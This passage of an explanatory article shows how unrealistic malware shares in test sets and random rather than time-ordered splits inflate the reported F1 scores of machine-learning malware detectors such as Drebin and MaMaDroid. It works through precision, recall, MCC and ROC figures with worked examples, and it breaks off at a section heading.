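# How biased test settings inflate the reported accuracy of machine-learning malware detectors

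## How malware detectors are trained, tested and scored

Malware is software that harms the people whose devices it runs on, for example by stealing their data, spying on them or running up charges in their name. A malware detector is a program that classifies files as malware or goodware (harmless software). Analysts used to write the classification rules by hand, and many antivirus products still depend on such rules. Researchers increasingly use machine learning instead, in which an algorithm derives the rules from many files already labelled as malware or goodware.

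Published F1 scores for malware detectors run as high as 0.99, according to *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019). A score of 1 means that a detector finds all the malware and never raises a false alarm. Pendlebury and colleagues retested three Android detectors, training each on apps from 2014 and testing it on apps from 2015 and 2016. Malware made up about a tenth of the total, roughly its share among real Android apps. Over the 24 test months, the F1 score averaged 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin. Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016) had reported 0.99 for MaMaDroid in the paper of the same name. The old and new figures come from different collections of apps, so the gap has several causes, and it takes separate experiments to tell them apart.

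### From an app to a verdict

Much of this research concerns Android, where researchers have a large public collection of date-stamped apps and enough published detail to rebuild one another's detectors. An Android app comes as an APK file, a type of ZIP archive. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues, 2022) describes the two parts that matter to a detector: the manifest, where the developer declares the permissions, hardware and components the app needs, and the compiled code. Static analysis reads both without running the app. It can cover all the code in the file, but it misses anything the developer has disguised or the app loads later.

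FakeInstaller is the largest malware family in the collection that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues assembled for *Drebin* (2014). A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share code or origin, so knowing one helps to detect the others. FakeInstaller apps are doctored copies of popular apps that, during installation, send text messages to expensive premium services owned by the malware's authors.

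Drebin first lists strings from the APK. Our app's manifest contains the permission SEND_SMS and an entry for telephony hardware. Its code calls sendTextMessage(), a function in the API (application programming interface) through which apps ask Android for services. Drebin collects eight kinds of string. The manifest supplies hardware, requested permissions, component names and the system messages the app responds to. The code supplies restricted API calls, suspicious API calls, the permissions the app actually uses, and network addresses.

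The list then has to become numbers. Arp and colleagues found about 545,000 different strings across their collection, so each app becomes a row of that many ones and zeros, with a 1 for each string the app contains. The average app has only 48 ones, according to *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018).

For training, Arp and colleagues gave these rows, each with its label, to a linear support vector machine. This algorithm looks for the flat boundary that separates malware from goodware with the widest possible margin. The outcome is one weight per string, positive where the string points to malware and negative where it points to goodware. To judge a new app, the detector adds up the weights of the strings the app contains:

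f(x) = sum of the weights w(s) over all strings s in app x

The detector labels an app as malware if its score f(x) exceeds a threshold t. A lower threshold catches more malware but also raises more false alarms. Across the FakeInstaller samples, the five largest contributions to the score averaged 1.12 for a call that sends text messages, 0.84 for the SEND_SMS permission, 0.57 for the telephony hardware, 0.52 for sendTextMessage() and 0.50 for permission to read the phone's state. These add up to 3.55, though strings with negative weights may lower the final score.

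The weights depend only on which strings separate the two labelled groups in the training data. A string that is more common in the malware only because of how the samples were collected can get a positive weight, just as a call that sends premium-rate messages does.

MaMaDroid is based on the idea that malware may make API calls in a different order from goodware. It traces the possible sequences of calls in an app's code, replaces each call with the package it belongs to (such as java.lang), and computes how often one package follows another. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current one. With 340 packages, the chain has 115,600 transition probabilities. A random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote, uses these probabilities to classify the app.

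DeepDrebin uses the same features as Drebin but replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues gave it two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, which let it respond to combinations of strings that a weighted sum cannot capture.

Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt Drebin and DeepDrebin from their published descriptions and ran the MaMaDroid developers' own code. They reproduced the baseline results before changing the test conditions, so faulty copies are unlikely to explain the low scores. They stressed that they were not singling out these papers for criticism and counted their own earlier work among the affected studies. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, kept Drebin and DeepDrebin but dropped MaMaDroid because it had performed so poorly.

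### Where samples and labels come from

These detectors need thousands of labelled files. The main public source for Android is AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg collection that held 27.4 million APKs from Google Play and elsewhere in mid-2026. VirusShare is a repository of live malware that researchers access by invitation. Mariconti and colleagues took most of their malware from VirusShare and the rest from the Drebin collection.

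Processing all of AndroZoo is hardly practical. Pendlebury and colleagues estimated that extracting the features of every app, about 8.5 million at the time, could take three years on their servers, so they sampled 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Kan and colleagues later sampled 259,230 from 2014 to 2018. Researchers drawing such a sample have to decide how much malware to include and which years and markets the apps should come from, and each of these decisions can change the score of the same detector.

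Labelling the files is also difficult, because an expert can examine one suspicious file by hand but not a hundred thousand. Some researchers label files by origin, counting apps from Google Play as goodware and files from VirusShare as malware. More often they use VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on any file a visitor submits and shows which of them flag it. The researchers then choose a VirusTotal threshold, the number of engines that must flag a file before they label it malware. Arp and colleagues required two out of ten selected engines. The files on VirusTotal are not a random sample of those on people's devices. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) point out in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* that submissions also come from researchers and the security industry.

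Researchers usually use the same labels to train a detector and to score its results. When a detector reproduces the antivirus engines' labeling mistakes, those mistakes are therefore counted as correct answers.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Malware is the positive class in this field, so a "positive" verdict means the detector has labeled an app as malware. In the following invented example, researchers test a detector on 1,000 apps, 100 of which are malware, and count the verdicts.

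| | Verdict: malware | Verdict: goodware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually malware | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Actually goodware | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here (80 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.935. Recall, which many papers call the detection rate or true-positive rate, is the share of the malware that the detector catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 80 / 100 = 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 80 / 125 = 0.64. The false-positive rate is the share of goodware that sets off an alarm, FP / (FP + TN), here 45 / 900 = 0.05.

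Readers easily confuse precision with the false-positive rate because both concern false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless apps that trigger an alarm, which in the example is only one in twenty and sounds tolerable. Precision depends instead on the share of alarms that are false, and the same 45 mistakes make up more than a third of all alarms.

The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

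F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table this gives 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a detector with perfect recall and a precision of 0.10 would get an F1 score of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.55. In terms of counts, F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula omits true negatives, so the 855 correctly passed apps raise the accuracy to 0.935 but don't affect F1, which is only 0.71 for the same verdicts.

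How low the false-positive rate needs to be depends on how the detector is used. Arp and colleagues reported that Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. They defended that rate by citing a survey that found American smartphones had an average of 41 apps installed in 2012. On a phone with 41 apps, a 1% rate means fewer than one false alarm on average. At the same rate, an app market that receives 10,000 harmless apps a day would get about 100 false alarms daily.

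### Random splits and what they assume

A detector that had memorised its training files would score perfectly on those files and fail on new ones. Researchers therefore test detectors on files kept out of training. The simplest way to do this, called holdout, is to set aside part of the dataset. Arp and colleagues randomly assigned 66% of their apps to training and 33% to testing, repeated the random split ten times and averaged the results.

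Ten-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by testing on every sample once. Mariconti and colleagues used it to evaluate MaMaDroid. They shuffled the samples and divided them into ten equal subsets, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each subset. They then averaged the ten scores, so a single lucky or unlucky draw matters less. Miller and colleagues described cross-validation as the most common way to measure performance in malware detection.

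Random holdout and cross-validation are both random splits, because they divide the dataset without regard to date. Both assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no sample depends on another and all come from the same distribution. If this assumption also holds for the files a detector will scan in use, those files will resemble the dataset as closely as one random part of it resembles another, and the score on the held-out part is a fair estimate of the score to expect later.

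The assumption is reasonable for some tasks. Miller and colleagues cite text recognition, where the shapes of letters change little from year to year. But malware authors change their programs to escape detection. Malware samples are also not independent, because members of one family share code, and a shuffle can easily put some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

Cross-validation cannot expose a fault that affects the whole dataset, such as an unrealistic proportion of malware, because all ten subsets have the same fault. It can expose a detector that has memorised individual files, because it tests the detector on files that were left out of training.

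### Experimental bias

Pendlebury and colleagues call such faults experimental bias, meaning any detail of a test setting that departs from the conditions of real use and can therefore mislead about performance. The term is unrelated to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, which concerns how closely a model fits its training data. It also does not refer to arithmetic errors or a badly chosen score. A researcher may compute and report precision, recall and F1 correctly, but the figures will still mislead if the test set is unlike anything the detector would encounter in real use.

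Under this definition, whether a test is biased depends on the conditions in which the detector will be used, and these vary. Most Android apps in circulation are goodware, for example, but most web addresses involved in software downloads are malicious, so a test set that is realistic for one task would be unrealistic for the other. Researchers therefore have to specify where their detector is meant to work before they can judge whether their test is realistic.

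Warnings came well before 2019. In *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments*, Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues (2012) noted that detectors that did well in the laboratory could do much worse in practice. They reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 that relied on running malware and found problematic assumptions about the datasets in a quarter of them. One of their guidelines asks researchers to consider whether training and test data should contain different malware families. In *Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection for Android Applications*, Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues (2014) objected to training sets that contain apps "from the future", newer than the apps in the test. Their conference paper, *Are Your Training Datasets Yet Relevant?* (2015), repeated the finding that choosing training malware at random gives significantly biased results. Miller and colleagues added that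 training labels, like training files, must predate the test. Pendlebury and colleagues agreed that training files must predate test files but considered this rule insufficient by itself. They also required malware and goodware to come from the same period, and the share of malware in the test to match its share in real use.

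## The share of malware in the test set and the choice of score

A detector's F1 score depends partly on prevalence, the share of malware among the samples it classifies. Pendlebury and colleagues use the term spatial bias for the distortion caused by an unrealistic ratio of malware to goodware. In one of their experiments, the F1 score of an unchanged detector rose from 0.30 to 0.96 when they removed most of the harmless apps from the test set.

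### How prevalence enters the F1 score

Let p be the prevalence, R the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate. Correctly flagged malware then makes up a share pR of all the files, and wrongly flagged goodware makes up (1 − p)f. Since precision is the share of alarms that are correct,

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware (R = 0.90) and flags 2% of goodware (f = 0.02). In a test set of 10,000 files, 10% of them malware, it catches 900 of the 1,000 malicious files and raises 180 false alarms on the 9,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900 / 1,080, or 0.83. If only 1% of the 10,000 files are malware, it catches 90 and raises 198 false alarms, so its precision drops to 0.31. R and f are the same in both cases, but precision is lower in the second because there are more harmless files to flag by mistake and fewer malicious ones to catch.

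| Share of malware | Precision | F1 | F1 for flagging every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.998 | 0.946 | 0.947 |
| 50% | 0.978 | 0.938 | 0.667 |
| 10% | 0.833 | 0.865 | 0.182 |
| 1% | 0.313 | 0.464 | 0.020 |

The last column is for a program that labels every file as malware. Its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of malware, so its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). When 90% of the files are malware, it scores about 0.95, slightly higher than the real detector. An F1 score of 0.95 on such a test set is therefore no evidence that a detector can tell malware from benign files.

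The real detector's F1 score hardly changes as the share of malware in the test set falls from 90% to 50%, but it drops steeply below 10%. A researcher who replaces a test set of mostly malware with a balanced one may see almost no effect and wrongly conclude that the share of malware doesn't matter.

These calculations assume that R and f stay the same as p changes. This assumption holds if the researcher keeps the same detector and threshold and only adds or removes randomly chosen files of one class. If the added goodware came from a different market, f might change.

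### Tests with 10% and 90% malware

Pendlebury and colleagues measured the effect on Drebin and MaMaDroid, again training on apps from 2014 and testing on later ones. They raised the share of malware in the test set by keeping all the malware and discarding goodware at random. They trained each detector twice, once on a set with 10% malware and once on a set with 90%.

| Detector | Malware in training | F1 with 10% malware in test | F1 with 90% malware in test |
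|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Drebin | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Discarding goodware does not change the number of true positives or false negatives, so recall stays the same. It reduces the number of false positives, so precision and F1 rise.

The detectors trained on 10% malware gained little because they missed so much malware. Even with perfect precision, F1 cannot exceed 2R / (1 + R), where R is recall. MaMaDroid's recall averaged 0.20 over the test months, which limits its F1 to 0.33, the same as its score with 90% malware in the test. Drebin's recall of 0.48 limits its F1 to 0.65, and it scored 0.62.

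Training on 90% malware produced the opposite fault. MaMaDroid's F1 score of 0.96 requires a recall of at least 0.92, so it must have caught nearly all the malware, and its low score in the realistic test came from false alarms. Solving the F1 formula for both test ratios gives MaMaDroid a recall of about 0.97 and a false-positive rate of about 0.50. The same calculation gives about 0.91 and 0.24 for Drebin. These values are rough because the scores were rounded, but they suggest that MaMaDroid flagged about half of all harmless apps even when its F1 score was 0.96.

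The share of malware in the test set also changed which detector scored higher. When both were trained on 90% malware, MaMaDroid scored higher than Drebin on the test set with 90% malware but lower on the one with 10%. Researchers therefore cannot defend an unrealistic ratio by arguing that it inflates every detector's score equally.

Spatial bias does not depend on the order of samples in time. In ten-fold cross-validation, which ignores dates, the score of Drebin trained on 90% malware rose from 0.56 to 0.98 as the share of malware in the test set increased. Kan and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger collection, with a test period that ran to 2018. When the detectors were trained on 90% malware, Drebin's score rose from 0.39 to 0.80 and DeepDrebin's from 0.39 to 0.84. When they were trained on 10% malware, Drebin's score rose only from 0.47 to 0.53 and DeepDrebin's from 0.36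 to 0.39.

### Why the training ratio is a free choice

A learning algorithm that minimises errors on its training data gives more weight to the larger class. If 90% of the training apps are malware, it can misclassify many of the harmless ones and still have a low error rate. Pendlebury and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine that uses only two features. As they raise the share of malware in training from 10% to 50% and then 90%, the boundary between the classes moves towards the harmless apps. The detector then classifies more of the feature space as malware, so it catches more malicious apps but also flags more harmless ones.

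Drebin caught 2,058 more malicious apps over the 24 test months when trained on 50% malware instead of 10%, but it also raised 2,763 more false alarms. The number of malicious apps it missed fell from 3,851 to 1,793, while false alarms rose from 965 to 3,728.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A developer who wants the fewest mistakes overall should train on the share of malware expected in use. One who worries more about missed malware may prefer a higher share, and Pendlebury and colleagues offer an algorithm for choosing it. Lowering the detector's threshold has a similar effect, but it only shifts the existing boundary, whereas training on a different share can change the boundary's shape.

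The training ratio is thus part of the detector's design, and the developer can keep the same ratio once the detector is in use. The test ratio stands for the files that will reach the detector, over which the developer has no control. For this reason Pendlebury and colleagues leave the training ratio open but restrict the test ratio with a rule they call constraint C3:

δ ≃ σ̂

C3 requires δ, the average percentage of malware in the test data, to be as close as possible to σ̂, the estimated percentage in real use. Pendlebury and colleagues kept the share of malware in their own dataset between 8% and 12% in each month. Researchers whose dataset contains too much malware can meet C3 by discarding some of the malware at random. Overestimating the share of malware in real use makes the F1 score too high, and underestimating it makes the score too low.

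### How common malware really is

C3 depends on a good estimate of the share of apps that are malware. Pendlebury and colleagues collected several estimates for Android. A large company in the industry told them in confidential emails that about 6% of apps were malware. AndRadar, a study of Android app markets, gave about 8%, and they cited Google's 2017 security report for a range of 6% to 10%. Their own analysis of AndroZoo's records gave 18.8%. They settled on 10% as a rough average, partly because a lower share would have left too few malicious apps per month for reliable statistics, unless they had processed far more goodware than their servers could handle.

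Kan and colleagues report that the share of malware in AndroZoo was 16.3% by 2023. They warn against treating 10% as a universal benchmark and recommend reassessing it regularly. Some estimates are far below the range that Pendlebury and colleagues collected. *Hey, You, Get Off of My Market* (2012) describes a 2011 search of 204,040 apps from five markets that found 211 malicious ones, or 0.1%. The search may have missed some malware, but it would have had to miss almost 99% of it for the true share to be 10%.

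The estimates also depend on what the researcher counts. Imagine an app store with 100 malicious apps that have 50 installs each and 900 harmless apps that have 10,000 installs each. Malware makes up 10% of the apps but only about 0.06% of the installs. If every phone had 41 apps, drawn at random from those installs, about 2% of phones would contain malware. A researcher could call any of these three percentages the prevalence of malware.

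Real figures differ in a similar way. Potentially harmful apps, Google's term for malware on Android, made up about 0.02% of installs from Google Play, according to conference slides from Virus Bulletin (2017). Outside Google Play, 1.22% of install attempts in 2017 ended with a harmful app on the device, VentureBeat reported from Google's figures. This understates the share of harmful apps a detector would have had to check, because Google's built-in protection had already blocked 74% of the attempts to install them. If that rate also held outside Google Play, about 4.7% of the attempts there involved a harmful app.

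Estimates of the share of devices with malware vary even more. Android Central's *Latest state of Android security* gives Google's figures as 0.08% of phones that installed apps from Google Play and 0.76% of phones that installed apps from elsewhere. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020) reports malware on 11.2% of 12 million Android devices, and unwanted apps of all kinds on 18.3%. Different definitions may explain part of this gap, since the 18.3% covers any app flagged by at least four antivirus engines, while Google uses its own categories of harm. *The Company You Keep* (2013) found infection rates of 0.28% with McAfee's list of malicious apps and 0.51% with several lists combined.

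The share of infected devices can't be used directly as p in the precision formula. A phone with one malicious app and 40 harmless ones counts as one infected device, but a detector that scans it has to judge 41 apps. The right unit depends on how the detector is used. An app market that checks new submissions needs the share of malware among submitted apps, and a scanner that checks each app before installation needs the share among install attempts.

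#### Company computers and downloads

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites a ratio of one malicious file to 55 harmless ones, or about 1.8% malware, from a test set built by Huynh and colleagues. Huynh and colleagues considered this ratio close to the prevalence reported from company computers, but called it a plausibility anchor, not a universal value.

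*An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) reports much lower figures from a direct count in two organisations. Of 3,655,928 email attachments and downloads from 2017 and early 2018, 2,942 were malicious, or about 0.08%. The share was 0.008% in one organisation and 0.58% in the other, more than seventy times as high, so one ratio may not be enough even for a single kind of customer.

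Software downloads are the usual example of a setting where malware is the majority, but it is clearly the majority only among the downloads that analysts managed to label. Trend Micro's *Understanding Code Signing Abuse in Malware Campaigns* lists 191,450 malicious, 43,601 harmless and 1,626,901 unknown files among downloads. Malware makes up 81% of the labelled files, but its share of all the files could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unknown files were harmless, to 98%, if they were all malicious. Adware and potentially unwanted programs, which some researchers would not count as malware, make up almost a third of the malicious files. In another Trend Micro study, *Naming the Unknown*, analysts could label less than 17% of 3 million download events by traditional means.

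The choice among these estimates has a large effect on the score. For the detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02, the formula gives:

| Setting | Share of malware | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All apps in AndroZoo, 2019 | 18.8% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lowest of the estimates behind the 10% figure | 6% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Company computers, 1:55 ratio | 1.8% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
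| The more affected of the two organisations | 0.58% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Installs from Google Play, 2017 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The test ratio should still be realistic, as C3 requires, but no single ratio suits every detector. A 10% malware share is a reasonable convention for classifying Android app files from 2014 to 2018, but it would be far too high for a scanner that checks every install from Google Play.

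Researchers don't need a separate experiment for each ratio of malware to benign files. If they report recall and the false-positive rate, anyone can calculate precision for a chosen prevalence. A test set of 10,000 files with 0.02% malware would contain two malicious files, far too few to measure recall, so it is better to test on many files of both kinds and calculate precision for the realistic ratio afterwards.

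### Balanced test sets in Windows research

Many Windows datasets contain about as much malware as goodware. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released *EMBER2024*, a collection of more than 3.2 million files, most of them Windows programs. For each week and file type, they drew equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, such as 15,000 of each for 32-bit Windows programs. The test set covers the last 12 weeks and holds 606,000 files, half of them malware. Half of its Android apps are also malware, although the estimates above suggest a much lower share for Android.

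*HilEnT* (2026) presents a detector that converts Windows files into images. To balance the two classes, its developers chose about as many harmless files as there were malicious ones in a Microsoft collection of 10,868 samples.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors on a random split of 749,986 files, about 53% of them malware. They used F1 to measure performance at deployment. For six detectors, they set the threshold so that 1% of harmless files would trigger an alarm. They did not adjust the false-positive rates of the other 24, which decide by majority vote. The best detector, a set of decision trees called EMBER GBDT, was one of the six and had an F1 of 0.99. With a false-positive rate of 1%, that implies a recall of about 0.99. If there were one malicious file for every 55 harmless ones, the same detector would have a precision of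 about 0.64 and an F1 of about 0.78.

Part of this loss comes from the threshold. Ponte and colleagues report that EMBER GBDT was almost perfect even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If its recall were 0.98 at that rate, its precision at the 1:55 ratio would be about 0.95. On a balanced test set, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision by less than one percentage point, so developers who rely on F1 have little reason to choose the stricter threshold.

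Alharbi and Syed propose a way to keep using such data. They note that EMBER2024's test set is 50% malware and plan to repeat their main measurements at more realistic ratios, including about 1:55. For each week, they will keep all the harmless files and draw a random subset of the malicious ones, repeating the draw several times to reduce the effect of chance. They have published the plan but not the results, so it doesn't yet show how much particular detectors' scores will change.

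A balanced test set is useful for measuring both recall and the false-positive rate, because it has similar numbers of malicious and benign files. It becomes a problem when researchers present its precision or F1 as the performance to expect in use.

### Spatial bias, the base-rate fallacy and badly chosen scores

In 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied the base-rate fallacy to intrusion detection, where software looks for attacks in network traffic. The fallacy here is to conclude from a low false-positive rate that most alarms are correct, ignoring how rare attacks are. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

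*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with one malicious case for every 100 harmless ones. Among 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless cases, a detector that catches 99% of the malicious cases with a false-positive rate of 1% raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Slightly more than half of its alarms are false, even though both rates sound excellent.

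In this example both rates are accurate, and the mistake is in how people interpret them. Spatial bias, by contrast, is a fault in the experiment. If a researcher tested the same detector on equal numbers of malicious and harmless cases, its precision and F1 would both be 0.99. A reader who knew to look at precision would still be misled, because that precision came from an unrealistic test. Pendlebury and colleagues draw this distinction when they describe their subject as settings that mislead whatever score the researcher uses.

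A badly chosen score is a third possible source of error, and it can mislead even when the ratio is realistic. Accuracy is a poor choice for a test set of 100 malicious cases and 10,000 harmless ones. The detector finds 99 of the malicious cases and has an accuracy of 0.990. A program that never raises an alarm finds none of them but also has an accuracy of 0.990, because it is right about all the harmless cases.

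Each mistake needs a different remedy. Readers avoid the base-rate fallacy by working out how many false alarms to expect for each correct alarm. To correct spatial bias, researchers have to change the test ratio or recalculate precision with the formula. If the score was badly chosen, they have to use a different one.

### What the different scores leave out

The following table gives three more scores for the detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.02.

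| Score | 90% malware | 50% malware | 10% malware | 1% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Recall at a 2% false-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Accuracy rises as malware becomes rarer in the test set because it increasingly depends on the easy verdicts on harmless files. Precision, meanwhile, drops from nearly 1 to 0.31. In an experiment with apps from different markets, Arp, Quiring and colleagues found that Drebin's accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, while its recall fell from 0.964 to 0.846.

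#### ROC and precision-recall curves

A ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots a detector's recall against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen malicious file higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Neither the curve nor the AUC depends on the share of malware in the test set, so that share can't inflate them, but they also don't show how many alarms will be false.

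Most of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) covers false-positive rates that are too high to accept in practice. A detector that ranks 1% of harmless files above all the malware and the other 99% below it has an AUC of 0.99, which is close to perfect. Yet it catches no malware at any threshold that flags less than 1% of harmless files. Arp, Quiring and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the AUC only up to a tolerable false-positive rate. With a limit below 1%, this detector would score zero.

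A precision-recall curve shows the same fault if the test set has a realistic share of malware. With 100 malicious and 10,000 harmless files, the detector's 100 highest-ranked files are all harmless, and its precision never exceeds 0.50. In a test with 100 files of each kind, only one harmless file would rank above the malware, and precision would reach 0.99. Arp, Quiring and colleagues recommend these curves for rare threats but warn that precision and recall can mislead when the test set contains too much malware. The excess malware inflates only precision, because recall doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to harmless files.

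#### The Matthews coefficient

For test sets with too much malware, Arp, Quiring and colleagues suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts of correct and incorrect verdicts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every verdict is correct and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to the true classes. A program that flags every file as malware has no true or false negatives, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which researchers by convention count as 0. The coefficient therefore reveals a weakness that F1 hides, since the same program scores 0.947 on F1 when 90% of the test files are malware.

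The Matthews coefficient still depends on the share of malware in the test set. For the example detector, it is 0.88 with 50% malware and 0.52 with 1%. A researcher who reports the coefficient from a balanced test set can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector will perform where malware is rare. The coefficient also combines missed malware and false alarms in one number, so a reader can't tell which error is more common.

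#### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Another option is to fix the false-positive rate at a level the user can tolerate and report the recall. The share of malware in the test set doesn't affect this score, which measures how much malware the detector catches for a given number of false alarms per harmless file. Alharbi and Syed instead set the threshold for a recall of 95% and report the false-positive rate.

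The result applies only at the chosen false-positive rate, which has to suit the intended use because a detector that is better at 1% may be worse at 0.1%. Readers also need the prevalence of malware to work out precision. With 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, five in six alarms are correct when prevalence is 10%, but fewer than one in three are correct when it is 1%.

The choice of threshold can itself inflate the result. If researchers pick the threshold that gives a rate of exactly 1% on the test files, they have used information they would not have in practice, and the rate on new files may be higher. Alharbi and Syed therefore set the threshold on files from before the test period and measure its recall each week.

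Measuring very low false-alarm rates also requires many harmless test files. With 1,000 of them, a single false alarm is a rate of 0.1%, and a detector that raises none could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.3%. If there are 55 harmless files for every malicious one, that uncertainty alone means the precision of a detector with 90% recall could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 1.

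## Training on software from the future

A test set with a realistic share of malware can still give a misleading score if the training set contains newer software than the test set. Pendlebury and colleagues found that MaMaDroid had an F1 score of 0.83 in ten-fold cross-validation but 0.32 when they trained it only on apps older than the test apps, with the same share of malware in both cases.

### Why training data has to come first

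Pendlebury and colleagues call the rule that cross-validation breaks constraint C1. In symbols:

time(s) < time(s′) for every training sample s and every test sample s′

The newest training sample must be older than the oldest test sample, which is called a time-ordered split. A random split of apps from 2014 to 2016 breaks this rule because both parts contain apps from all three years. A researcher may then train a detector on apps from December 2016 and test it on apps from January 2014.

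A random split inflates accuracy by putting variants of the same malware family in both the training and test sets. Suppose a new family appears in 2016 and has 100 variants. Ten-fold cross-validation puts about ten of them in each subset, so each time the detector is tested on one subset, it has already trained on about 90 variants from the other nine. It has therefore learned positive weights for the strings that the family shares. A detector trained on apps from 2014 has no such weights, because the family did not exist yet.

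Even very small families usually end up on both sides of a random split. In ten-fold cross-validation, the chance that a test variant from a family of n has at least one relative in the training set is about 1 − 0.1ⁿ⁻¹. That is 90% for a family of two and 99% for a family of three.

In real use, some of the malware a detector meets belongs to families it has trained on and some does not. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, measure this with the family overlap:

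Φ = test malware from families that also occur in the training set / all test malware

In an invented example of how the overlap affects the score, a detector catches 95% of malware from families in its training set and 30% of malware from new families. It flags 1% of goodware, and 10% of the test apps are malware.

| Family overlap | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
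| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

A random split keeps the overlap close to 100%, regardless of what it would be in practice. All three rows use the same detector, and most of the loss comes from malware that it labels as harmless.

Chow and colleagues computed family overlap for two published collections of Android apps from 2014 to 2018, taking 2014 as the training year. New families steadily replaced those of 2014 in the Transcendent collection, but there was no clear trend in APIGraph. All five detectors they tested scored higher on APIGraph, as one would expect if new families make a test hard. But the collections also differ in their markets and labels, so family overlap may explain only part of the gap.

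### How software changes

Concept drift is change over time in the software a detector has to classify, which makes its training data out of date. New malware families are one cause. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) covers about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015 for lack of data. Only ten of the 1,380 malware families identified in it appeared in every year covered up to 2024.

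Old malware families change too. Among those ten, airpush and plankton kept fairly stable features, while umpay, fakeapp and dnotua changed considerably. A detector can therefore miss malware from a family that was in its training set.

Harmless apps also change, and a feature that once pointed to malware may stop doing so. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sending the phone's SIM card details over the network. This used to be a simple way to recognise malware, but harmless apps now do it for two-factor authentication. A detector with a large positive weight for this behaviour would raise more false alarms each year, even though the weight was correct for its training data.

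### Drebin and MaMaDroid in time order

To measure the effect of a random split, Pendlebury and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on their whole collection of 129,728 apps, of which 12,735 were malware. They compared the scores with those from their time-ordered test, which used apps from 2014 for training and apps from 2015 and 2016 for testing. Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison with their 259,230 apps, again training on 2014 but testing on every later year up to 2018. Malware made up about 10% of the apps throughout.

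| Detector | Collection | F1, random split | F1, time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2014–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2014–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin | 2014–2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin | 2014–2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

In the time-ordered test on data from 2015 and 2016, the detectors failed mainly by missing malware, so their recall was low. Precision still averaged 0.75 for Drebin and 0.77 for MaMaDroid, meaning about three in four alarms were correct. A user who looked only at the alarms might not have noticed the problem.

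The table's last figure, 0.36 for DeepDrebin, may be too low. Kan and colleagues also report monthly F1 scores for detectors trained on data from 2014. Over the same four years, DeepDrebin's monthly scores average 0.49, well above the table's figure, while Drebin's average 0.50, close to the 0.47 in the table. DeepDrebin's F1 score fell by at least 0.35 on either figure.

#### Taking apart MaMaDroid's 99%

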